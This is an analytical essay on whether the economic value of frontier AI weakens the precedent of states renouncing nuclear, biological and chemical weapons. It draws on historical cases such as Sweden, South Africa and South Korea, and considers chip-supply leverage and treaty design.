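# Does the economic value of AI undermine the precedents of states giving up weapons?

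## What is the economic objection to using weapons renunciations as a precedent for AI?

States have often given up weapons they had built or could have built. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts that in the early 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, listed eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany still have none, and South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them. Most governments have also joined treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.

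People who want an international ban on the most dangerous AI systems rely on the record of states giving up weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and a protocol against blinding laser weapons as precedents for its central prohibition. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the nuclear, biological and chemical treaties as precedents for checking compliance.

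A common economic objection is that weapons renunciations are no precedent for AI, because states gave up almost no income with the weapons and would give up a great deal with AI. A government that closes a bomb programme saves the programme's budget and frees its physicists for other work, whereas one that closes a profitable AI industry loses tax revenue, export earnings and any benefits the technology brought to hospitals, laboratories and other firms.

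Renunciation here means a state's decision to stop, dismantle or never start a programme that it is able to carry out. A country that could not have built a bomb has therefore not renounced one. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on whether self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, defines it similarly but refers to "economically relevant domains", which makes commercial value part of the definition. An uncontrollable system is one that its developers could not reliably direct, correct or shut down. How much a state would lose depends heavily on which of these it gives up, because frontier AI already earns money, while the earnings of a superintelligence are a forecast.

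AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who builds it and how easily it spreads. Firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). Once a developer has released a model openly, very little can stop others from copying it. These differences mainly affect whether states could enforce a renunciation, while the economic difference affects whether they would want one.

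### Two kinds of economic loss

Programme cost is what a state loses by running a programme: the spending, the engineers who could have worked on something else, and any trade, aid or credit that other countries withhold in protest. Forgone gain, which economists call an opportunity cost, is the income, growth or civilian benefit the state loses by giving the programme up. A high programme cost is a reason to renounce the programme, while a high forgone gain is a reason to continue it, so "the economic cost" could support either decision unless the type of cost is specified.

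The ledger below compares two imaginary programmes. All the figures are invented, in billions a year.

| | Bomb programme | AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and diverted talent | 2 | 40 |
| Lost trade, aid and credit | 1 | 0 |
| Programme cost (the two lines above) | 3 | 40 |
| Forgone gain | 0 | 100 |
| Effect of closing it | 3 richer | 60 poorer |

Closing the bomb programme leaves the state 3 billion a year better off. The AI industry costs much more to run, but closing it causes a net loss of 60 billion, because it saves 40 billion in chips, electricity and salaries but loses 100 billion in income and benefits.

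The ledger leaves out security, which is the reason governments build bombs. Suppose this government would have paid 5 billion a year for the protection it expected from the weapon. Closing the programme then improves its accounts but leaves it 2 billion worse off by its own reckoning. The AI column also leaves out the harm that an uncontrollable system might do.

Limiting AI would also take income from companies and investors, who can lobby to keep it, whereas the treasury bears the costs of a bomb programme. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects firms with a stake in frontier AI to work hard to meet the formal conditions for lifting any limit, whatever the drafters intended.

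Finke also compares the risk of catastrophe from AI to that from nuclear and biological weapons, and the economic benefit that restrictions on AI might forgo to that of industries restrained by environmental rules. If that is right, weapons treaties supply only half of the comparison, and evidence of how states behave when restraint costs them income has to come from elsewhere.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) draws a sharper contrast by comparing AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions. It rates the strategic value of nuclear weapons as high but the economic incentives to develop them as weak, while it rates AI's strategic and economic value as extreme. Dasdan argues that either motive would keep AI development going without the other. Commercial competition would still drive states on if they settled their military rivalry, and the military motive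 would remain if companies agreed to slow down. The ratings are one consultant's qualitative judgements, not measurements, but the argument about two independent motives does not depend on them, and it adds to the objection.

### The objection in premises

Set out step by step, with the kind of evidence that bears on each step, the argument runs as follows.

1. The weapons programmes that states abandoned earned nothing. Budgets, trade records and histories of the programmes test this.
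2. States were able to abandon them because they lost so little by doing so. Evidence about governments' motives tests this, and so do cases in which a society gave up a technology that did pay, or banned a weapon while keeping the civilian industry next to it.
3. Advanced AI earns a great deal and will earn more. Company revenues and economists' models of growth test this, once someone has specified which systems a state would be giving up.
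4. Therefore the weapons precedents do not carry over to AI. This step depends on whether a ban would reach the systems that make the money, and on how a state should weigh a large gain against a chance of disaster.

The claim that the programmes earned nothing is plausible for warheads and nerve gas, but less so for the technologies behind them. Dasdan, who contrasts the programmes with AI on economic grounds, also grants that civilian nuclear power and the chemical and biological industries are large sectors that states can partly separate from the weapons. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on whether states gave up a weapon or a whole technology, and the same question comes up for AI.

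The objection depends mostly on its second premise, which is a claim about causes. The nuclear arsenals that states have kept earn no more than the ones they abandoned, so a lack of income cannot explain why South Africa disarmed and Israel did not. It might still be true that a government will consider stopping only if it would forgo little income. But the weapons cases alone cannot establish that, because forgone income hardly varies among them.

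The objection is that weapons renunciations do little to distinguish between two hypotheses. One is that states give up a technology when they judge it dangerous enough. The other is that they do so only when it is dangerous and also earns them nothing. Both predict that some states will abandon bombs, but the difference matters for AI because AI is economically valuable.

This supports the weak conclusion that the weapons precedents by themselves give little reason to expect states to renounce a lucrative technology. It doesn't show that renouncing AI is impossible, which would take some general law about profitable technologies rather than a shortage of precedents. The precedents also still have other uses. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case and found that many use it for concepts such as deterrence,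 for warnings about what fails, or to get ambitious proposals a hearing. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely similar. The objection applies when someone cites the weapons record as evidence that states would actually give AI up.

### Who makes the argument, and in what form

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that, as a general rule, states cannot entirely forgo a technology that brings "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", though they may be able to delay it or regulate its use. The three write for Mechanize, a company whose business is automating jobs. They argue that one inventor's refusal changes little, because once the prerequisites for an invention exist, somebody makes it, and often several people do so at once. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, for example, found the same process for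 smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Barnett and colleagues think bans can hold where a technology has good substitutes or brings benefits slowly, which is how they explain the limits on nuclear power and human cloning. AI, they say, promises to raise productivity in virtually every kind of work, so a country that declined it would quickly fall far behind.

The phrase "economic or military" makes it hard for a critic to combine Barnett and colleagues' argument with the usual economic objection. Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear weapons as the true test of whether humanity can control a technology, because nothing else can replace them, and they point out that many countries built and stockpiled them. The usual economic objection requires that states lost little by giving such weapons up. If the bomb conferred an overwhelming advantage, then Sweden and Japan passed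 up something very valuable, and the law that states always hold on to such advantages has exceptions. If it did not, the existing arsenals are poor evidence for that law. Barnett and colleagues could fairly answer that Japan and Germany had a substitute in American protection, but then the outcome depends on what else a state can get, which governments can sometimes change.

In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago makes the related complaint that the essay opens with a sweeping claim, that technologies appear almost spontaneously when conditions allow, and then retreats to a narrower one about technologies with a decisive advantage. Drago considers the narrower claim unfalsifiable, because whenever a society declines or delays a technology, a defender can say that the advantage was not decisive. Drago's main counterexample is renewable energy. Fossil fuels once had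 no good substitute, and governments and investors paid to develop solar and wind power for years before either could compete on price.

The charge of unfalsifiability is partly right, but it can be remedied by judging the size of the advantage from what people believed before anyone knew whether the technology would go ahead. The energy example is weaker. It shows that public money can create an alternative to a profitable technology, which counts against the idea of a fixed course. But countries kept burning coal and oil while they built the alternative, so the example is little evidence about forgoing a technology outright. Both sides also have a commercial interest. The Mechanize essay ends with an invitation for software engineers to apply for jobs, and Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that work for individual users as an alternative to full automation.

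Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a version of this objection in which money is one obstacle among several. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because rival companies would build the same systems nearly as fast, authoritarian states would carry on, and no meaningful enforcement mechanism exists. He raises money a little later, when discussing much milder measures such as controls on chip exports. He writes that AI can earn "literally trillions of dollars per year" and is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very difficult to restrain it at all, though he does not say it is impossible.

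Amodei's position has since shifted. He called for a slowdown in September 2026, and on 30 November he disclosed in a second essay that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In that essay he still described pausing or halting as "infeasible and undesirable". In December he backed a pause on the condition that it be a verifiable global freeze including China, as Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. This condition concerns rivals and inspection, not lost income. Anthropic had listed its shares less than two weeks before the November essay, so his doubts about stopping fit the company's financial interest, while his conditional support for a pause runs against it.

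Much of what people say about the harm of stopping AI development applies only if one country stops alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which argued that a one-sided moratorium would delay innovation and hand China an enormous advantage. If every country stopped, China would not gain this advantage, but each country would still forgo the gains from the delayed innovation, so only the delay is part of the economic objection.

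Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, gives the most useful statement of the objection, even though he argues that people underrate how often states and companies hold back from promising technologies. He has collected dozens of such cases. Technologies that nobody built leave few traces, and in hindsight observers tend to assume that an abandoned project could never have worked. They could likewise assume that an abandoned weapon was worthless. Yet Maas also lists features that seem to have made past restraint easier and that are weak or missing in AI. One is that the technology needed long development, might not have paid off, and had no profitable uses in the meantime.

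Unlike a half-finished bomb, AI earns income at every stage of development, because companies sell each generation of models while they train the next. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) similarly argues that a state either has a nuclear weapon or lacks one, while AI's strategic value grows by degrees, well before anything like superintelligence. The income from sales makes AI development harder to halt, because it helps pay for the work and investors can see that it does. It also means that a country could stop short of superintelligence and keep selling the systems it already had.

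## Were the abandoned weapons programmes a pure economic cost?

The weapons earned nothing, so the first premise of the economic objection mostly holds. The programmes behind them are harder to classify, because some shared reactors, uranium plants or laboratories with valuable civilian work. In most of the nuclear cases, foreign governments also offered cheap fuel, loans or sanctions relief to a government that stopped, or threatened to withhold them from one that continued. Several states therefore gained financially by renouncing nuclear weapons, which is a stronger economic motive than having little to lose.

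### Sweden

Sweden began studying nuclear weapons in 1945 and gave up the option in 1968, when it signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, without ever building a bomb. *Nuclear Weapons Research in Sweden* (Jonter) describes how planners designed the civilian nuclear programme so that parliament could add weapons to it later. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) puts the defence researchers' goal at 100 tactical weapons. AB Atomenergi, owned four-sevenths by the state and the rest by 24 industrial firms, carried out the civilian programme. Its reactors were to burn natural uranium and use heavy water to slow the neutrons. A country with its own uranium can run such a reactor without buying enriched fuel from abroad, and if the operators change the fuel often, the reactor also produces weapons-grade plutonium.

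The main civilian argument for this design was self-sufficiency. Sweden had large deposits of low-grade uranium, and the Suez crisis of 1956 had shown how risky it was to depend on imported oil. In the late 1950s, the United States cut its uranium prices sharply. A Swedish inquiry in 1959 estimated that home-produced uranium would cost 70% more than American uranium. The inquiry's industry experts wanted to import, even though this meant accepting foreign inspectors, but the majority recommended going ahead with a large uranium plant for the sake of independence.

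American prices kept falling. In 1966 the United States guaranteed Sweden enough uranium to run its first six power reactors until 1996, in return for a pledge of peaceful use. Swedish power companies ordered light-water reactors, which need enriched fuel and are a poorer source of plutonium for bombs than heavy-water reactors. The last heavy-water power station, at Marviken, never ran. Engineers judged part of its design unsafe, the alterations would have cost 40 million crowns, and Sweden dropped the project in 1970.

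So the bomb option added cost to a civilian programme that did have value, and giving up the option left most of that value intact. Engineers used the skills they had learned in the heavy-water years on the light-water reactors, which ran on cheaper fuel. Jonter adds that the United States lowered the price of enriched uranium to limit the spread of weapons, since every buyer had to promise not to use it for bombs.

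Cheap fuel was one of several reasons Sweden gave up the bomb. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, also lists public opposition, American diplomacy and stronger international norms. Support for a Swedish bomb fell from 40% in 1957 to 17% in 1965. The armed forces also worried about their budgets, since the air force had a new fighter to pay for and the other services expected to lose money to nuclear weapons. There is still reason to give the fuel price a good deal of weight, because a government commission under Olof Forssberg concluded that the civilian programme took priority and the military plans had to fit around it. If that is right, the bomb option lost its main support as soon as a cheaper reactor became available for the civilian programme.

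### South Africa

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them in 1990 and 1991. Stumpf (1995), a nuclear official who chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, puts the programme's cost at less than 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate. Stumpf doesn't say what the total covers, and whether it includes the uranium enrichment plant would matter a lot.

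That plant had civilian uses. It made fuel for a research reactor after the United States stopped supplying it in 1976, and later some test fuel for the Koeberg nuclear power station near Cape Town. It also served as a trial for a much larger plant that would fuel Koeberg regularly. The larger plant closed in March 1995 because its costs were too high for a world market with a glut of enriched uranium. Officials had also tried to turn a planned test reactor into a commercial one, but gave up by 1989 for economic reasons. Enriching uranium at home seems to have had civilian value mostly because other countries refused to sell South Africa fuel, and little of that value remained once it could buy on the open market.

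The refusals cost money as well. Washington kept South Africa's advance payment for the cancelled research fuel until 1981. The national electricity company, Eskom, owned uranium that an American plant had already enriched, but a 1978 American law stopped Eskom from shipping it to France to be made into fuel rods. The US Department of Energy still billed Eskom for the enrichment. Eskom got out of the arrangement only in 1984, at a substantial loss.

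None of this made South Africa give up the bomb at the time. Stumpf argues that the cut-offs backfired, because they used up what little leverage Washington had and convinced the South African government that joining the treaty would be worthless while apartheid lasted. The dates partly fit this argument. The government officially changed the programme's aim from peaceful explosives to a deterrent in about 1977 and approved a strategy for using it in April 1978, during the dispute over fuel. However, Cuban troops were also building up in Angola in those years. Stumpf also worked for the state corporation that the cut-offs hit, so his account is not neutral.

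By 1989 the Cubans were leaving, President F. W. de Klerk was preparing political reform, and membership of the treaty now offered real advantages. NTI, an American organisation that tracks weapons programmes, says that the government, isolated from the world economy, saw more benefit in giving up the bombs than in keeping them. Economic pressure seems to have mattered once the government was ready to change the policies that had isolated it. Giving up the bombs alone would probably not have eased that pressure much.

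### South Korea and Taiwan

Foreign money gave more direct leverage over South Korea. Its ruler, Park Chung Hee, told Korean journalists that he had directed scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977, according to the National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear, Part I* (2017). The plan depended on a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and South Korea was negotiating to buy one from France. American officials judged that the country's power industry would not need reprocessing for the foreseeable future. The industry did need reactors, and South Korea had asked the US Export-Import Bank for a $132 million loan and $117 million in credit guarantees to buy its second one, Kori-2.

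The National Security Council staff proposed to use that dependence. In *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a memorandum to the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, Lodal and Elliott describe a plan to tell Seoul that the French plant could jeopardise the Kori-2 loan. In a follow-up memorandum, they noted that a Korean agreement would also improve the chances of an export licence for the first reactor's fuel. The Korea Times (2008) reports that on 25 September 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, demanded that Seoul drop the French plant. Washington indicated that if Seoul did so, it could have a reactor it wanted from Canada. South Korea cancelled the French contract early the next year, and the Canadian reactor began operating in 1983.

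South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the spring of 1975 but was still pursuing the French plant that autumn. Since the treaty alone had not stopped it, the pressure over loans and fuel looks more important. Hersman and Peters, in *Nuclear U-Turns*, point out that South Korea traded more with the United States than with any other country and owed it billions of dollars. But they add that Kissinger also threatened to withdraw every American soldier from the peninsula, so the pressure was not only economic.

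Later events help to separate the effect of the economic threat from that of American protection. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter announced that American ground troops would leave, and South Korea restarted its work on weapon design. South Korea slowed the work again when Carter dropped the plan in 1978. Its reliance on American trade and credit can hardly have changed much in those two years, but its confidence in American protection changed a great deal. The economic threat seems to have been enough to restrain the work only while South Korea expected the troops to stay.

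In 1967, three years after China's first nuclear test, Taiwan's defence ministry proposed a secret $140 million weapons programme. Hersman and Peters call that an enormous sum for an island that was still developing. Taiwan, too, had civilian reactors that ran on foreign fuel. In the 1970s the United States threatened to cut off the fuel and hinted at a freeze on arms sales, and Taiwan agreed to dismantle its reprocessing facilities and return plutonium to the United States. Taiwan began building new facilities in 1987 but stopped the next year, again under American pressure.

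The United States had to keep up its pressure on Taiwan. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* describes secret confrontations in 1976, 1977 and 1978, and concludes that Taiwan tried hard to resist even though it was so dependent on the United States. A supplier who attaches conditions to fuel or credit has to keep checking that they are met and be willing to repeat the threat.

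### Libya, Ukraine and Kazakhstan

Libya announced in December 2003 that it would dismantle its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It had bought most of its enrichment equipment on the black market and had never put it to civilian use. Libya depended on oil exports, and US sanctions had kept American oil companies out for years. The United States lifted most of the sanctions in 2004, after the equipment had left Libya.

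Libya gained only part of its sanctions relief by giving up its weapons. The United Nations had lifted its own sanctions three months before the announcement, in return for a settlement over the Lockerbie airliner bombing. The United States had also invaded Iraq that spring, on the ground that it held such weapons, and historians still disagree about whether fear of attack or the prospect of trade influenced Muammar Gaddafi more. Sanctions relief did not protect Gaddafi, whom rebels overthrew in 2011 with the help of NATO air strikes, and other governments may well take that into account when they consider any similar offer.

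In 1991, Ukraine inherited roughly 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads and Kazakhstan roughly 1,400. Moscow still controlled the launch codes, so neither country could have used its arsenal without a good deal of further spending. Asterisk describes Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus as having traded their warheads for economic and security assistance.

Uranium is the one part of a warhead that civilian buyers want, and a state can sell it only by scrapping the warhead. Under a 1993 deal, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium over twenty years and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel for about $17 billion. Ukraine received its share as fuel for its power stations, which Russia agreed in 1994 to supply in exchange for the uranium in the warheads that Ukraine sent back. In the same year, Kazakhstan sold the United States about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that the Soviet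 Union had left at a metals plant.

### The American biological programme

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. No foreign lender or supplier had leverage over him. The programme cost tens of millions of dollars a year, a tiny part of the defence budget, and Nixon's advisers doubted that it was worth even that. Germs act slowly and their spread depends on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The advisers also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

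Most of what was useful in the programme stayed in use. Part of its main site, Fort Detrick in Maryland, became a cancer research centre, and the production plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas became a toxicology laboratory. Army scientists kept working on vaccines and other defences. Of all these cases, this one comes closest to the economic objection's picture of a programme that cost money, earned nothing and left no income behind when it closed.

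### Solingen's theory of trading coalitions

Economic offers and threats may have helped to end the bomb programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, but similar ones failed for a long time in North Korea. The best-developed explanation is in *Nuclear Logics* (2007) by the political scientist Etel Solingen, which compares nine countries in East Asia and the Middle East. Solingen argues that governments whose leaders want to integrate their countries into the world economy have stronger reasons to avoid nuclear weapons than governments that reject integration.

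*The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (Solingen, 1994) explains how this is supposed to work. A ruling coalition is the set of groups that keeps a government in power, and some coalitions consist largely of exporters, bankers, internationally minded firms and the professionals who work for them. Since the 1970s, countries that refuse nuclear inspections have risked losing markets, loans, investment and technology. A company that needs foreign computers would normally take no interest in nuclear policy, but it becomes interested when that policy threatens its supplies.

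Solingen's second mechanism is domestic. Large and secretive nuclear programmes enlarge the state bureaucracies and military budgets that economic reformers want to cut. Solingen cites an estimate that a weapons programme would have taken three-quarters of total spending under one of India's proposed five-year plans. Argentina and Brazil cut their nuclear investments while cutting state spending generally. Reformist coalitions see little benefit in the weapon to begin with, so they do not see giving it up as trading something valuable for money.

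Protected industries, state employees, and nationalist or radical religious movements often form the opposite kind of coalition. They lose less from isolation because they depend on the home market or the state, and they can use the bomb as a symbol of independence.

South Korea is Solingen's clearest example of the first kind. Its economy relied on foreign loans and export markets and was growing by more than 10% a year. A break with the United States would have threatened the growth that kept Park in power. North Korea is the clearest example of the second. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, after a feeble attempt at economic reform. In 1993, after the economic ties that other countries had promised failed to appear, it announced that it would leave. The theory also covers changes within one country. In India, Prime Minister Morarji Desai, whose government was the first to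 loosen the country's inward-looking economic policy, strongly opposed the weapons programme in the late 1970s.

### Criticisms of the theory

The most common criticism is that American protection, rather than trade, explains the East Asian cases. In *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers of *Nuclear Logics*, Solingen accepts that alliances played a significant part but denies that they were enough. North Korea, Pakistan, Britain and France all had powerful allies and built bombs anyway, while Egypt, Libya and South Africa gave up their efforts without a security guarantee from such an ally. Japan made its main nuclear decisions in the 1970s, when its confidence in the United States was at its lowest and Nixon's officials were hinting that they could accept a Japanese bomb.

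This is a good argument against the view that alliances explain everything. It is less useful for working out how much trade mattered in South Korea and Taiwan, where trade and protection came from the same country and both favoured restraint. Solingen concedes something similar about Japan, where so many causes favoured restraint that it can't be attributed to any one of them.

Another rival explanation stresses American policy. Bell (2023) describes research that credits the United States with coercing or persuading West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan to end their programmes. Solingen replies that the United States tried the same thing elsewhere and failed, so something about the target state must matter too. According to van Hooft's (2020) review of *Atomic Assurance*, Alexander Lanoszka finds that American coercion mattered less than people assume, but that programmes were easier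 to stop when the ally depended on the United States economically or technologically.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, helps explain why sanctions can look weak. Since the late 1970s, when the US Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions have failed to halt programmes already under way but have deterred states from starting new ones. The countries with the most to lose from American sanctions never started programmes, so the sanctions fell mostly on isolated regimes that could withstand them. This fits Solingen's account well, and it means that famous failures such as North Korea are a poor guide to what economic pressure can do.

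Events since 1994 have fit the theory less well. Solingen's article cited Nawaz Sharif, a champion of free markets and foreign investment who became Pakistan's prime minister in 1990, as a leader open to giving up nuclear weapons. In May 1998 Sharif, back in office, ordered Pakistan's first nuclear tests, although the United States had offered aid if he held back and threatened sanctions if he did not. India had tested its own weapons two weeks earlier, after seven years of opening its economy. India's tests arguably still fit the theory, because a nationalist party had just taken power there. Sharif's decision is harder to explain, since he seems to have put matching India ahead of the economy. The theory describes a tendency, as Solingen said from the start, and a strong enough rival can override it.

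Solingen also limits the theory to second-tier powers that were still deciding whether to build a bomb. In the 1994 article, she attributes the first five nuclear states' decisions to arm almost entirely to competition over security. Two of those five, the United States and China, now have the most capable AI developers.

### The economic term changes sign

In most of the nuclear cases, then, economic considerations favoured giving up the programme. But governments also wanted the bomb for security and status, and changes in those motives often mattered more than money.

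The usual objection is that states gave up weapons when they had nothing to lose, and that AI would give them something to lose. The objection is stronger if, as the record suggests, many of them also stood to gain from stopping, through cheaper fuel, reactor loans, access to oil markets or uranium they could sell. A state that closed a profitable AI industry would start without those gains and would also lose income, so it would have an economic reason to continue instead of one to stop. Only the biological programme suggests that a state may renounce a weapon without much economic inducement either way, and that weapon seemed nearly useless.

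The economic pressure on states to give up nuclear weapons programmes came largely from policy. Before the 1970s, a country could refuse inspections with little harm to its trade. American laws and agreements among the nuclear suppliers then imposed economic penalties for refusing, and American fuel pricing had already made the alternative cheaper. Other governments could in principle adopt a similar policy for AI.

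### Could outsiders make restraint on AI pay?

Rosenthal and Stern, quoted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, describe the agreement a country must sign before the United States will sell it nuclear material. The buyer promises not to use the material for explosives, accepts international inspection, and asks for American consent before enriching or reprocessing it. Cooperation ends if the buyer breaks the inspection rules or tests a weapon. A similar agreement for AI would cover advanced chips, access to large data centres, or the use of another country's AI services. The buyer would promise not to train certain systems and would let inspectors check. Asterisk also considers computing power the most likely choke point for AI, since developers need so much of it and outsiders can locate the machines.

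The sums would be very different, though. In the earlier ledger, closing the imaginary bomb programme left the state 2 billion a year worse off once it counted the lost security, so outsiders could make stopping the better choice with penalties or rewards worth slightly more than that. For the imaginary AI industry, the penalties or rewards would have to exceed 60 billion a year, even without counting any military value.

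A lender can only add to the cost of a programme, but a chip supplier can also reduce the gain, because an AI industry can't earn its 100 billion without chips. If a cut-off reduced that income to 30 billion while the industry still cost 40 billion to run, the industry would lose 10 billion a year and there would be no economic reason to keep it. The supplier could also ask for less than closure. Seoul got its Canadian reactor after it dropped the French plant, and a country could likewise keep its chips and most of its AI income if it agreed not to build the most dangerous systems. The threatened loss of chips would then have to outweigh only the extra income from those systems, which could be far less than the income from the whole industry.

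This kind of bargain works when a state needs its suppliers more than they need it. In 1975 the United States was South Korea's main trading partner, creditor and protector, and the Kori-2 loan mattered little to the American economy. No country has that kind of leverage over the United States today. A few smaller economies make things that American AI companies cannot easily replace. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, South Korea makes much of the specialised memory used with them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. But Taiwan and South Korea still depend on American protection, as they did in the 1970s, and chips are a large part of their exports. If they threatened to stop selling, Washington would know that doing so would hurt them at least as much as the United States.

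China is less dependent on the United States for protection, but American technology controls have given it a strong reason to build its own chip industry. South Africa made its own reactor fuel for a similar reason. The fuel was expensive by world standards and worth making only because nobody would sell South Africa any. Rosenthal and Stern call secrecy and denial "waning assets", because other countries industrialise and the knowledge spreads. They also warn that buyers will go to whichever supplier sets the fewest conditions, unless all suppliers apply the same rules. A chip embargo might therefore restrain a large economy for several years, but each further embargo would probably work for less time.

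Miller found that sanctions worked on states that had not yet started a weapons programme and had a lot to lose, but failed against programmes already under way. Conditions on access to chips and cloud computing could plausibly discourage a middle-sized country from starting its own superintelligence project. Miller's finding suggests they would be less effective against the American and Chinese industries, which already exist.

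The nuclear powers were similarly divided into leaders and followers. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union formed what Asterisk calls a tacit partnership, using their alliances and exports to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They were far less successful at restraining themselves, and still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other at the end of the Cold War. A similar partnership would be of limited use for AI, because the leading developers are the most likely to build an uncontrollable system first.

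The leading powers could instead put conditions on each other. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and American companies design the chips that Chinese developers most want to buy, so each country has something it could withhold. Neither could dictate terms as the United States did to South Korea, and any bargain would have to bind both. Nixon's 1969 decision is the only case here in which a leading power stopped without a bargain or outside economic pressure, and it did not require giving up an industry.

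## How have treaties banned a weapon and kept the civilian technology?

Nixon closed the American biological weapons programme without giving up vaccines or antibiotics. The main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons attempt something similar for every country that joins. In this kind of partial renunciation, a state gives up one class of a technology and keeps using the rest. Where this works, the state forgoes very little income, even if the technology as a whole is worth a great deal. But negotiators have to find a workable boundary between the weapon and the industry, and countries need a way to check that nobody has crossed it.

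### Nuclear power under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The ban therefore starts very late in the process of making a bomb, and a member may enrich uranium, run reactors and separate plutonium from the spent fuel. The centrifuges that enrich uranium to about 4% for a power station can also enrich it to the roughly 90% that weapon designers prefer, and reaching 4% takes more than half of the work needed to reach 90%.

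Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. Each government declares what it has, and the inspectors compare its records with their own measurements. They also seal containers and install cameras. They aim to notice quickly if roughly enough material for one bomb goes missing. The agency defines that amount as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form.

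At first, nuclear inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere until the Gulf War of 1991. According to Asterisk, 140 states have since accepted stricter rules that give inspectors more information and faster access, but accepting them is voluntary. A government can also stay within the rules until it is very close to a weapon. Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021, far above the level a power station needs, and Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025.

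Drawing the boundary late preserved almost all the civilian value of nuclear technology. About thirty countries generate nuclear power, and most of them have no nuclear weapons. Some have lost the chance to buy enrichment or reprocessing plants because suppliers are reluctant to export them. That loss is usually small, since Sweden and South Africa both found that buying fuel on the world market was cheaper than making it.

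The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises do not have to accept these inspections. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that the IAEA is a model for monitoring regional powers and that great powers have never submitted to anything as invasive. The second claim is broadly right about nuclear material but slightly too strong overall, because under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. The great powers' record on inspections matters for AI because the leading developers are in the United States and China.

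Argentina and Brazil kept even the most sensitive civilian nuclear technology. Both had secretly learned to enrich uranium by the 1980s, and both refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair to countries without nuclear weapons. In 1990 Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, closed a deep shaft that the armed forces had dug at an air base in the Amazon, apparently for a nuclear test. By then civilian governments had replaced military ones in both countries, and their presidents had begun to visit each other's enrichment plants.

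In 1991 Argentina and Brazil agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up a joint agency to check. Inspectors from each country visit the other's plants, and the IAEA checks alongside them. Neither country had to give up enrichment, and a Brazilian plant at Resende now makes part of the fuel for the country's power stations. In 2004 Brazil put up screens there to hide its centrifuges from the IAEA, saying the design was a commercial secret. Under a compromise, inspectors could follow the uranium through the plant without a full view of the centrifuges.

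### Nuclear explosions as a civilian industry

In 1991, Argentina and Brazil gave up one supposedly civilian technology, nuclear explosives for engineering work. For years they had claimed a right to use them, but they renounced it because, they said, nobody could tell a peaceful nuclear explosive from a bomb.

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission approved Project Plowshare, a programme to find industrial uses for nuclear explosions, which released a great deal of energy for their price. By the end of 1958, the physicist Edward Teller, who directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, had proposed harbours and a canal in Alaska, oil extraction from tar sands, and artificial underground reservoirs, according to the Nevada National Security Site (2023). According to Distillations, a magazine on the history of science, the enthusiasts looked for problems that a big enough explosion could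 solve, rather than asking whether a bomb was the best solution to a problem.

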